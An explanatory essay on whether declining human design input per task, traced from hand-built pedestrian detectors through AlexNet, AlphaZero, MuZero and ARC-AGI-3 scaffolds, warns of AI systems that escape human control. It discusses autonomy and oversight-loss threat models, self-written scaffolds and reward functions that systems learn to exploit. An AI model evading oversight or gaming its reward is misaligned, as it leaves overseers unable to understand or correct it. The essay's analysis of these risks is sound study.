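# Does Declining Human Design Input per Task Signal Rising Autonomy Risk?

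## The question and the background it needs

Human design input is the work and knowledge that people put into enabling an artificial intelligence (AI) system to do a task. Around 2010, building a system to find pedestrians in photographs took a great deal of design input, and the system could do nothing else. In 2026, a user can describe a new visual task to a general-purpose model in a paragraph of English, and the model will attempt it even though nobody engineered it for that task. The question is whether this decline in design input gives early warning of dangerous AI systems that gain abilities without human help, act without human direction, or escape human oversight.

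### From one job to any job

Pedestrian detection illustrates the older way of working well because researchers compared their detectors on a shared test, the Caltech benchmark of 2009. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the field when the benchmark had results from more than 40 detectors. A typical detector slid a window across the photograph, 64 pixels wide and 128 high, roughly the proportions of a standing person. Inside the window it computed ten quantities, called features, that its designers had picked: how sharply the brightness changed at each point, how much of that change ran in each of six directions, and three measures of colour. The detector pooled the features over small blocks of pixels and passed the results to a classifier, a rule for telling windows with a person from windows without one. Learning happened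 mainly in this last step, where the classifier was trained on example pictures.

Better features drove much of the progress. The earliest design on the list had a miss rate of 95% by the benchmark's measure. A later detector with features for brightness change and colour reached 56%, and an exhaustive search over block sizes lowered that to 50%. Omran and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in features to "extensive trial and error", though they also found that the choice of training pictures explained more of the difference between detectors than anything else. Their own best system combined ideas from several earlier ones and reached 22%. It included a second detector for people in pairs, which drew on knowledge that helps with pedestrians and little else.

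Pedestrian detection was typical. According to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), pattern recognition for decades took "careful engineering and considerable domain expertise" to design the part of the system that turned raw pixels into something a classifier could use.

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on 34 visual capabilities, using written instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 89.1 out of 100 at finding objects in a picture, on a measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, compared with 78.4 for a dedicated detector. But the same model scored only 23.8 at identifying cells and tissue on microscope slides, compared with 57.1 for a dedicated network and 82.0 for people.

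*MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 54 classic vision tasks, such as tracing edges or marking what had changed between two pictures. The models got one English system prompt for all the tasks and a written statement of each, with no worked examples or extra training. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, with 65.2 out of 100. Older hand-designed methods averaged 16.6 on the 34 tasks where they applied, and the top three models beat them on 28 to 31 of those. That comparison somewhat favors the models, because for 13 tasks Tang and colleagues excluded scenes that a tuned classical method could handle. The hand-designed methods did better on real photographs than on computer-generated scenes, while the general models did worse. Dedicated networks still win some tasks by a wide margin. One for images of the retina scored 97.5, while the best general model scored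 18.8.

A person can now get a first attempt at a very wide range of visual tasks by writing a paragraph of English, although task-specific engineering still gets better results on some of them. The model used took a great deal of human work to build, and how much of that work to count toward any one task depends on how design input is defined.

### How machines learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. For a picture, the inputs are the colour values of the pixels. They pass through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes on a number computed from the total. The last layer's outputs are the answer, for instance a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. Deep learning uses networks with many layers.

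Training sets the network's weights. Software feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would increase or reduce the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process with the next example. The layers between input and output come to compute useful features because doing so reduces the error, without anyone specifying which features to compute.

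A label is the right answer that a person has attached to an example. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers of a yearly image-recognition contest obtained labels on the scale that deep learning needs. They collected photographs from Flickr and search engines, more than 1.4 million for the 2012 contest, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to check which of 1,000 categories each one showed. The organisers also decided which categories to keep. They removed obscure ones, and dropped "New Zealand beach" when the contest began to ask where in the picture an object was. AlexNet, a neural network trained on these labels, won in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner, which used hand-designed features. Large language models get most of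 their training without such labels, because they learn to predict the next word of existing text, which already contains the right answer.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a score instead of from correct answers. It tries actions in a game, a simulation or a real task and receives a number, called the reward, that reflects how well things went. Training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. No one needs to know the best action in advance, but the designers have to define the reward, and the system will learn whatever raises it, whether or not they intended that.

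In self-play, a system practises a game against copies of itself. Its opponent improves as it does, so the two stay closely matched, and it can generate as many games as computing power allows. The method needs the rules of the game, or some stand-in for them, and a clear way to tell who won, but not records of how people play.

### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The essay's title became the field's name for this pattern. By general methods, Sutton mainly means learning and search, in which a program works through many possibilities. Both keep improving as computing power grows. He argues that building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but that the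 benefit levels off and the built-in knowledge may eventually hold the system back.

Sutton explains this by the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Over a typical research project, however, the available computing power looks roughly fixed, so researchers who want better results soon build in their knowledge of the subject, and find it satisfying when it works. Slightly later, far more computing power becomes available and general methods do better. Sutton grants that the two approaches need not conflict in principle, but he thinks they do in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other and because built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale up.

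He gives four examples. The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of the many researchers who had tried to exploit human understanding of the game. Go followed about 20 years later. There too people had put enormous effort into avoiding search through knowledge of the game, and there too search won, this time together with self-play, from which programs learned to judge how good a position was. (Learning had played little part in the 1997 chess program.)

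The speech example comes from a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that took much more computation, and the statistical approach won. In vision, early researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, cylinder-like shapes, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of distinctive patches in an image. Sutton wrote that modern networks keep only convolution and certain invariances. Convolution means applying the same small filter at every position in an image, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. Convolution is also a human design, but it is useful for almost any visual task.

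Vision changed more slowly than this summary suggests. In 2014 Omran and colleagues still saw no clear evidence that deep networks were good at learning features for pedestrian detection from pedestrian data. The survey *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020) covered systems that combined hand-made and learned features as well as systems that used only learned features. This does not contradict Sutton, because his claim is about the long run, but that also makes the claim hard to refute at any particular date. He also chose his four cases because they were prominent, and he does not count the fields in which built-in knowledge has remained competitive.

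Sutton was advising researchers on where to put their effort, and he did not discuss in the essay whether the resulting systems would be safe, predictable or easy to control. One passage is still relevant to safety. He wrote that the contents of minds are so complex that people should stop trying to build them in, and should build only methods that can find good approximations to that complexity. The search for those approximations "should be by our methods, not by us". A reader worried about oversight may take this as advice to build systems whose contents nobody chose. Sutton did not draw that conclusion, and getting from his lesson to a warning takes several more steps of argument.

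### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument from falling design input to danger runs like this:

1. Human design input per task has fallen.
2. Where it falls, systems gain abilities faster, and in places nobody planned.
3. Where it falls, people understand and control systems less.
4. So its decline warns in advance of systems that act beyond human control.

Premise 1 is a historical claim about what people did when they built AI systems over roughly the past fifteen years. Records of that work could settle it if people agreed on what to count. Sutton's examples are mostly relevant to this premise.

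Premises 2 and 3 are causal, which makes them harder to establish. Abilities did grow over the same years, but so did computing power, the supply of data and company spending, and any of these might explain the growth. Premise 2 requires that, of two systems alike in those other respects, the one with less human design would gain abilities faster, or would gain more abilities that its builders had not intended. Premise 3 is the same kind of claim about oversight, which means understanding a process and having informed control over it. The reasoning is that the engineers who chose ten features for a pedestrian detector could say what each feature measured, whereas nobody chose the individual weights of a neural network.

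Premise 4, which is also the argument's conclusion, is predictive. It treats design input as a leading indicator, a quantity that changes reliably before the thing it is used to predict. An indicator need not cause what it predicts (a falling barometer does not cause a storm), so premise 4 could be true even if premise 2 or 3 were false, as long as the decline reliably came before the danger for some other reason. Premise 4 could also be false even if the other three were true, because most of the decline might have happened long before any system could act beyond human control, or because the same decline might come before both harmless and harmful systems.

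The last premise also involves a kind of autonomy that premise 2 leaves out. Premise 2 is about learning autonomy, a system's ability to acquire a skill without people designing for that skill. Acting beyond human control requires acting autonomy as well, the ability to pursue a task over many steps without human direction. A system can have one without the other. For example, a program that taught itself chess through self-play, without learning from human games, still only chooses chess moves.

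## What counts as human design input for a task

Whether human design input per task has fallen depends on which work counts. Comparing a pedestrian detector, AlexNet and a general-purpose model from 2026 requires describing what each system contains before it learns, distinguishing its achievements from its developers', and dividing the work of building it among its tasks.

### What a system has before it learns

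The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate forms of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a machine, "innate" means present before learning starts, and *a*, *r* and *k* together make up the system's prior. In the best pedestrian detector of 2014, the algorithms included the sliding window and the classifier's training procedure. The ten features were a form of representation, the fact that people often walk in pairs was knowledge, and the example pictures were experience.

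Marcus gave no units for the variables and did not specify *f*, so the equation is effectively a checklist. A true blank slate would have *r* and *k* at zero and *a* close to zero, perhaps a single rule for adjusting weights after a reward. Marcus argued that no working system can be like this. Under the No Free Lunch theorem, no learning algorithm is best for every problem, so choosing any algorithm favours some problems over others. He cited a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues for the same point about representations.

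The checklist also helps identify design work that is easy to overlook. Whoever builds a neural network decides how many layers it has, what its inputs and outputs represent, how fast its weights change and how many examples it trains on. Marcus complained that researchers rarely acknowledge these choices as innate machinery. Some of the choices apply to more tasks than others. A method for adjusting weights is general design because it works for almost any task, while an output layer with one unit for each of a thousand kinds of object is task-specific.

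A large prior does not always take much human work. In animals, evolution supplied it. Marcus saw evolution as a way of building in prior knowledge and rejected the reply that it is just slow learning. A developer who downloads a trained network and adapts it to a new task may need only a few minutes' work to start with everything the network has already learned. Marcus's formula describes what a system starts with, whereas human design input is the work people did to put it there.

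### Skill that developers buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task reveals little about a system's intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like by supplying unlimited priors or training data. Suppose an engineer solves an IQ test problem and writes the solution into a program. The program will solve the problem, but the only intelligence involved was the engineer's. Data can also produce skill in this way. Chollet described a table that stores a huge number of video game situations with a good move for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough entries, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better than before at anything unlike its entries.

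Chollet therefore distinguished two kinds of generalization, or ability to handle new situations. System-centric generalization means handling situations that the system has not encountered, such as photographs outside its training set. Developer-aware generalization means handling situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. This second definition treats the developer as part of the system, so the machine no longer gets credit for knowledge the developer put in.

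His formal measure builds on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million zeros have a very short program, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly do not. For a chosen range of tasks, and a level of skill that counts as solving each one, Chollet defined intelligence as

the average over tasks of ω · θ · Σ p · GD / (P + E)

The terms are as follows.

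- ω is the value placed on solving the task. It is a subjective choice that makes different tasks comparable.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as a solution.
- The sum runs over curricula, the possible sequences of training that bring the system to that level, and *p* is the probability of each. A system that gets there only some of the time therefore scores lower.
- GD is generalization difficulty. Take the shortest program that solves the task when tested. GD is the fraction of it that is still missing for someone who has both the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.
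- P is the prior, the fraction of that solution which the system's starting state already supplies. Built-in information that is irrelevant to the task hardly counts.
- E is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during training, as a fraction of the same solution.

Chollet illustrated generalization difficulty (GD) with labelled points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. The simplest program that fits both, "true if above zero", fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labelled true. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. GD measures how much of the simplest program would have to change to handle the test point.

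Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and two systems always reach the same score on it. The first started with 600 of those bits built in, received 200 from training and worked out the remaining 200 itself. Its ratio of bits worked out to bits supplied is 200 / (600 + 200), or 0.25. The second started with 100 bits, received 200 from training and worked out the other 700, so its ratio is 700 / (100 + 200), or about 2.3. The two systems are equally skilled, but by Chollet's measure the second is more than nine times as intelligent at this task.

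Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Yuri Gurevich (2024) pointed out that program lengths depend on the programming language. Theorists usually accept this, because changing the language changes any length by no more than a fixed amount. But that amount can change a ratio greatly. If two programs are 1 and 100 bits long in one language, and another language makes both a million bits longer, the ratio goes from 1/100 to 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Gurevich accepts that agreeing on one language in advance would solve this problem, but he also objects that no program can compute algorithmic complexity, or even approximate it to within a fixed margin. He still thinks the mathematics can serve as motivation and inspiration.

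Skill still means little until one knows what went into it. But Chollet's P, the relevant information a system has when it starts a task, can also move in the opposite direction from human work. A foundation model trained once on broad data starts a new task with much relevant information, so its P for that task is high even if no one designed anything for it.

### Dividing the cost among tasks

In *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) listed the resources that AI systems use: data, knowledge, software, hardware, computation, network facilities, time and "manipulation". The last of these covers most hands-on human work. They complained that researchers report a system's performance but leave out much of what went into it. They examined five versions of DeepMind's board game programs, and for all five, the published papers only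 partly described the built-in knowledge.

They also separated costs by how often they arise. Developers pay a system cost, *C*, once, to conceive and produce the system. Each application *j* then adds a cost of its own, *C^j*, so that for all applications together the total is

C + ΣC^j

Speech recognition is an example. Developers trained some early recognisers once and then adapted them to thousands of users, which took extra hours for each user. More recent recognisers do not need this adaptation, so *C^j* is lower. As the number of applications grows, *C* is spread more thinly, and the average cost approaches the average application cost. Increasing *C* can therefore be worthwhile if it lowers the cost of every later application.

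For human hours alone, *C* corresponds roughly to general design and *C^j* to task-specific design. The match is imperfect because Martínez-Plumed and colleagues include all resources, as well as burdens on people outside the company. For example, when companies replaced telephone staff with automated customer service, they saved labour but took up callers' time and frustrated them. The callers spent that time using the system, so it isn't design input.

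### Telling design from other human work

Most of the work that people do on an AI system is operation or review, task-specific design, or general design. Operation or review is work they have to repeat each time the system performs the same task. Task-specific design is work they don't have to repeat for the same task, but would have to do again before the system could perform a different one. General design is work they wouldn't have to repeat in either case.

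Operation means starting, instructing and correcting a system in use. Review means checking what it produced. Someone who looks at every pedestrian that a detector flags is doing review, however much expertise it takes. One reason to exclude review from design input is that counting it would make premise 3 of the argument in the previous section partly true by definition. That premise holds that people understand and control systems less where design input falls. If review counted, fewer hours of checking would reduce design input as well as people's understanding and control.

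Data is the material a system learns from, and the human work involved is collecting, selecting and cleaning it. Supervision is the correct answers or ratings that people supply for a system to learn from. It differs from engineering because the people who supply it do not decide how the system will work. The total should still include supervision, on a separate line, because people do this work before the system can perform the task and for that purpose. If it were left out, a team that stopped designing features and hired a thousand labellers would seem to have eliminated human work.

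### Borderline cases

The rules of Go are task-specific design. A programmer writes them once, every later game uses them, and chess needs a different set. Marcus emphasized such built-in rules in his critique of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had no built-in rules, only the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. Measuring design input in hours understates the importance of the rules of Go, because they take little time to program but a system that learns by self-play needs them or a substitute.

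A reward function is harder to classify. In Chollet's formalism the scoring function is part of the task, so writing one adds nothing to the system's prior. But the hours people spend writing one count as design input when the purpose is to let a system learn the task. The amount of work varies enormously. The rules of Go already determine who won, and Atari games display a score meant for human players. For other tasks, developers may need a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes building verifiers and collecting the knowledge for a new field as expensive, and expects AI to spread first to fields where that investment pays off.

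Image labels count as supervision, but the work of setting up the labelling counts as design. The organisers of the ImageNet contest did design work when they chose its categories, while the workers who checked the photographs supplied answers. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues would list labelled pictures under data and the teaching of a robot under manipulation, and they accept fuzzy boundaries between categories as long as every resource is listed somewhere. Labelling also becomes general design once other researchers train on the same pictures for other purposes.

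A prompt counts as design input if it serves many requests rather than one. A user who asks a model to find the pedestrians in one photograph is operating it, while a developer who spends a week testing instructions and then uses the best version on every future photograph is designing. The same test applies to a scaffold (also known as a harness), which is the software, prompts and tools that people build around a model.

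The amount of human design input varies widely on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that the foundation's paper describes. Its small games are played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The official prompt is the same for every game, so it involves no task-specific design. The model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win and how to reply. At the other extreme, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves. Scaffolds fall in between. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold. The foundation keeps scaffolds with strategies for its games off the official leaderboard because it does not want to measure the human intelligence that went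 into them.

Human text scraped from the web is the most disputed case. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that imitating text gives a model a good prior from which it can learn by experience. Sutton disagreed, saying that prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true or right, and that a model that only predicts text has no goal that would make one response right and another wrong. He did agree that human knowledge goes into these models, calling them a use of massive computation that is also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

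People who wrote web pages were not building an AI system, so their hours are not design input. The hours that developers spent collecting and filtering the pages are general design, and the hours of experts whom a company pays to write training examples for one task are task-specific. A language model still relies on human knowledge it learned from the text. In Chollet's terms, that knowledge counts as experience if measurement starts before training and as a prior if it starts afterwards, but design hours can be counted without choosing between the two. A trend in these hours therefore shows how much new work people have to do for a task, but not how much the system relies on human knowledge overall.

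### Why "the fraction" is ambiguous

Even if people agree on what to count, the claim that the human fraction is shrinking can mean different things. Suppose a company spends 10,000 hours on general design and then 100 hours on each task.

| Number of tasks | Total hours | Hours per task | Task-specific share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 10,100 | 1% |
| 10 | 11,000 | 1,100 | 9% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 200 | 50% |
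| 1,000 | 110,000 | 110 | 91% |

As the company goes from one task to a thousand, its average hours per task fall by 99%, while the share of hours spent on task-specific work rises from 1% to 91%. Someone could cite the first figure as proof that human design is vanishing, or the second as proof that nearly all the work now goes into individual tasks. Yet each new task still takes an engineer 100 hours to add, the same as the first.

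Hours per task also depend on how finely the tasks are divided. Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories could count as one task or a thousand, and counting it as a thousand makes each seem to need very few hours. The ARC Prize Foundation faced a similar problem when it had to decide whether two of its games were different. It tested whether a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. Few real tasks come with solution programs to compare.

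From here on, human design input per task therefore means the task-specific human hours needed to reach a set score. In the example, it stays at 100 hours however many tasks the company adds. Unlike an average over all tasks, which would fall whenever someone lengthened the list, this measure falls only when a given task takes people less work.

The score has to be fixed because more hours usually produce more skill. We would therefore learn little about the trend by comparing the hours behind an early pedestrian detector with those behind a much more accurate one. The same problem arises with current models. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 38.3 out of 100 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in a simple scaffold, while scaffolds developed under human direction have reached 100. The score compares the number of moves a system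 needs with a human baseline. The task-specific hours are close to zero if the score is set at 35, but they include all the work on those scaffolds if it is set at 100.

The hours "needed" are those a competent team would have to spend with the general tools of its day, which may be far fewer than a particular team did spend. If no design that anyone has tried reaches the score, as with Opus 4.6 in the game where it scored 0.0% both ways, we can say only that the hours needed exceed those already spent.

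The definition has drawbacks. An hour in which someone thinks of convolution counts the same as an hour spent adjusting a learning rate. The quantity also would not change if the company in the example had spent ten million hours on general design instead of 10,000, so it can fall even while the total work that people put into AI rises greatly.

### Three ways the quantity can fall

Computation and data can replace human design, as Sutton described and as happened with AlexNet. If people have to label new data for each task, supervision replaces part of the human work removed from design. More data about a task can also raise a system's skill at that task without making it any better at learning others, as with Chollet's lookup table, so a fall in design input that comes from adding data is weak evidence of learning autonomy.

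According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), scaffolds similarly tend to become simpler as models improve, because models take over work that the surrounding software used to do. However, the boundary between model and scaffold is blurred because developers now train leading models together with particular scaffolds.

Spreading general design over more tasks lowers the average design input per task, as in the table. It lowers task-specific hours only if the general work removes steps that each task used to require, as it did when speech recognisers stopped needing customisation for each user. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* gives a recent case. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold. After OpenAI turned on two settings, one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning available and one that condenses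 long histories, it scored 38.3%, the figure Lehmann and Vahdati cite. OpenAI already used both settings in its chatbot and its coding tool, so neither was made for these games.

The effect was also large for a later model on games that are not public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a score of 99.9% with OpenAI's own adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize publishes such results separately because it thinks they answer different questions. Both scores required almost no task-specific hours beyond those spent connecting the model to the games, and the 37-point difference came from general design.

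Ideas also move from special to general use. The ARC Prize Foundation gives the example of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Outside researchers first added it to models, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. However, the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that a generic scaffold takes less engineering but may help little with the particular difficulty of a task, and recommends a general base with adapters for each field. Those adapters still take task-specific hours to build.

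Finally, AI systems can do the designing. Lehmann and Vahdati gave models a nearly empty code repository, instructions for connecting to ARC-AGI-3 and a standard coding tool. Each model then wrote its own scaffold, played five games with it and revised it twice, with no human edits or advice. Across 27 runs, the scaffolds scored anywhere from zero to nearly the maximum. On 20 games not used for revision, the two rounds of changes added an average of 2.8 points (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4), so they may have had no real effect. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found clear benefits from automatic revision on the same benchmark, in a setup where the scaffold's memory, skills and tools could all change during a run.

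People spent fewer hours on design in these experiments, but a scaffold still contains design decisions about what the model sees, what it remembers and when it acts. Those decisions are written in code that a person could read. Lehmann and Vahdati's own work on the setup was general design, which served all 27 runs.

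## From AlexNet to MuZero: what people still had to build in

The fall in task-specific design is easiest to follow in image recognition and games. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built most of the game-playing systems and usually stated in its papers what each new version no longer needed. None of the papers gives hours of work, so readers have to infer the time saved from the components people stopped building.

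### AlexNet

Earlier image classifiers relied on hand-designed features, whereas AlexNet learned its own. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with 60 million weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, ending in one output for each of the 1,000 categories. On the test pictures from the 2010 ImageNet contest, its five best guesses did not include the right category 17.0% of the time, a far lower error rate than that year's winning system had. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs).

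People still supplied AlexNet's labels, its list of 1,000 categories and the arrangement of its layers, including convolution. Convolution is a design that works for many tasks, whereas the labels were useful mainly for those categories and similar ones.

### DQN

Atari video games need no labels, because they display a score. DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned from that score in 2015. For each situation *s* and each joystick action *a*, the network estimates a number Q(s, a): the total reward that the player can expect after taking that action and playing as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for slightly less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a factor γ just below 1. If the action brings a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s′*, the estimate should equal

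r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the new situation. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the two.

This procedure tends to be unstable with a large neural network because successive screens look alike and each adjustment also changes the target the network is trained to match. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues addressed both problems with general design solutions. For the first, they stored past play and trained on random samples of it. For the second, they calculated the target with an older copy of the network, which they updated only occasionally.

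DQN received the pixels, the score and the number of available actions, but no information about what the actions did. Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 49 games, all with the same layout and settings. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 games, even though some of them used extra knowledge about Atari games. On 29 games it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball behind the wall. It did badly at Montezuma's Revenge, which requires planning much further ahead.

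### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go players have to think many moves ahead, and DQN had no mechanism for that. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. This procedure explores possible continuations from the current position. It favours moves that look promising and moves it has rarely tried, and it keeps a running average of how each one turned out. The networks guide the search by suggesting moves and estimating who is winning.

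AlphaGo required a lot of task-specific design. Its networks first learned from records of human games and then improved through self-play. Its inputs included hand-made features such as a group's "liberties" (the empty points next to it) and whether stones could be captured or escape. The programmers also supplied the rules, which the search needed to work out the position after each imagined move.

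AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped the human games and the hand-made features. It started with random moves and improved by alternating search and training. Search found better moves than the network would suggest by itself, so training adjusted the network to predict those moves and the eventual winner. The improved network then made the next search stronger. According to the paper's conclusions, which Marcus quotes, learning without human data took only a few more hours than learning from expert games and led to much stronger play in the end. AlphaGo Zero beat the strongest earlier versions by a large margin, and the speed of its progress started a separate dispute about how fast AI in general might advance.

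DeepMind still gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, the search procedure and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value. These symmetries let the team turn each position into eight training examples. During the search, the program randomly rotated or reflected each position before the network evaluated it, so that errors tied to one orientation would average out. The team used an automatic optimisation method to tune the search settings specifically for Go.

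### AlphaZero

Chess lacks these symmetries, since pawns move only forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board. To cover Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with one algorithm, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed the rotations and reflections. They also allowed for draws and used nearly the same settings for all three games. AlphaZero learns by reducing the error

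(z − v)² − π · log p

together with a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the result that the network predicted. π is the share of its effort that the search gave to each move, and *p* is the probability that the network gave to each. The second term is smallest when *p* matches π.

Conventional chess programs contained decades of task-specific work. Stockfish, a world-champion program, judged positions by hand-designed features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. It also had special rules for which lines to examine more deeply, a tuned book of openings, and tables of perfect play for positions with six or fewer pieces and some with seven. AlphaZero used none of this. After nine hours of training, it played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. In shogi, it won 90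 of 100 games against the champion program Elmo and drew two.

In Go, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. It therefore reached at least that level without the symmetries, though it may have needed more computation. After eight hours of training, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. The full version of AlphaGo Zero had trained about 100 times as long, and Silver and colleagues did not try to match it.

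AlphaZero still had some knowledge of each game built in, which its paper lists. The search used the rules to generate positions, recognise the end of a game and score it. The rules also determined the format of the input. A chess position entered the network as 119 grids of eight by eight squares. Most showed where each kind of piece stood over the last eight positions, and others recorded castling rights or the number of moves without progress. Shogi needed 362 grids and Go only 17. The output format also differed by game, and in chess it included separate grids for knight moves and promotions. The amount of random exploration depended on the typical number of legal moves, and the maximum length of a game depended on how long games usually last.

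Writing these formats takes knowledge of the rules but no skill at the game. Some of the work was also optional. When Silver and colleagues replaced the chess and shogi output grids with a plain list of moves, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same.

### MuZero

AlphaZero's search could see exactly what any move would lead to, because it had a perfect simulator of the game. No such simulator exists for most real tasks. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced it with three functions that MuZero learns together:

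- *h* turns recent board positions or screen images into a hidden state, a set of numbers that represents the current situation.
- *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward it expects.
- *f* takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and an estimate of the final result.

To plan, MuZero applies *h* once and then uses *g* and *f* to explore imagined continuations. In training, it takes a stretch of real play, applies *g* to five of the actions played, and compares the resulting predictions with the rewards, the results and the search's choices. The hidden state only has to lead to good predictions, so it doesn't have to resemble a board or a screen.

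In AlphaZero's search, the rules determined the position after each move, excluded illegal moves, and identified the end of a game. MuZero's search uses a learned model for all three. It can therefore continue past checkmate, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same result. The network also soon learns not to predict illegal moves, because they never occur in its training games.

MuZero still received a good deal from its designers:

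- the legal moves in the actual position, though not in imagined ones
- the result of each finished game, or the score in Atari
- formats for boards and moves, similar to AlphaZero's
- the tree search itself
- one group of settings for board games and another for Atari, with 800 imagined continuations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

The formats could also carry knowledge of the rules. In chess, MuZero received the last 100 positions instead of eight so that it could predict draws correctly, since a game can end in a draw after a long run of moves without progress. In Atari, the designers took more care to leave such knowledge out. The search works best when its value estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the program rescales them using the highest and lowest values found so far in the current search. Schrittwieser and colleagues rejected an easy alternative, dividing by a game's highest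 possible score, because it relies on game-specific knowledge.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, MuZero used a learned model and AlphaZero used a perfect simulator, yet MuZero still matched AlphaZero when the search ran for ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier system. But MuZero did worse than the human tester on six games, and it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

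For Go, this step probably saved very few hours of human work. Someone who trains MuZero on Go still needs a program that enforces the rules in the real games, and the search could use that same program. The saving is larger where a system can act in an environment that nobody can simulate accurately. Schrittwieser and colleagues had such uses in mind, including robotics and industrial control.

### DreamerV3

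A learning algorithm that works well on video games may fail on a robot until an expert adjusts its settings, known as hyperparameters. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, a system designed to remove that work. DreamerV3 trains three networks. A world model compresses what the system observes and predicts what will follow from each action, a critic estimates how good the predicted situations are, and an actor chooses actions. The actor and critic learn from sequences of up to 16 steps predicted using the world model. In the real environment, the actor picks each action directly, without a tree search.

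Much of the usual tuning deals with differences in scale. One task may give a reward of 1 and another a reward of 10,000, and settings that suit one can make learning fail on the other. DreamerV3's networks therefore predict transformed values:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

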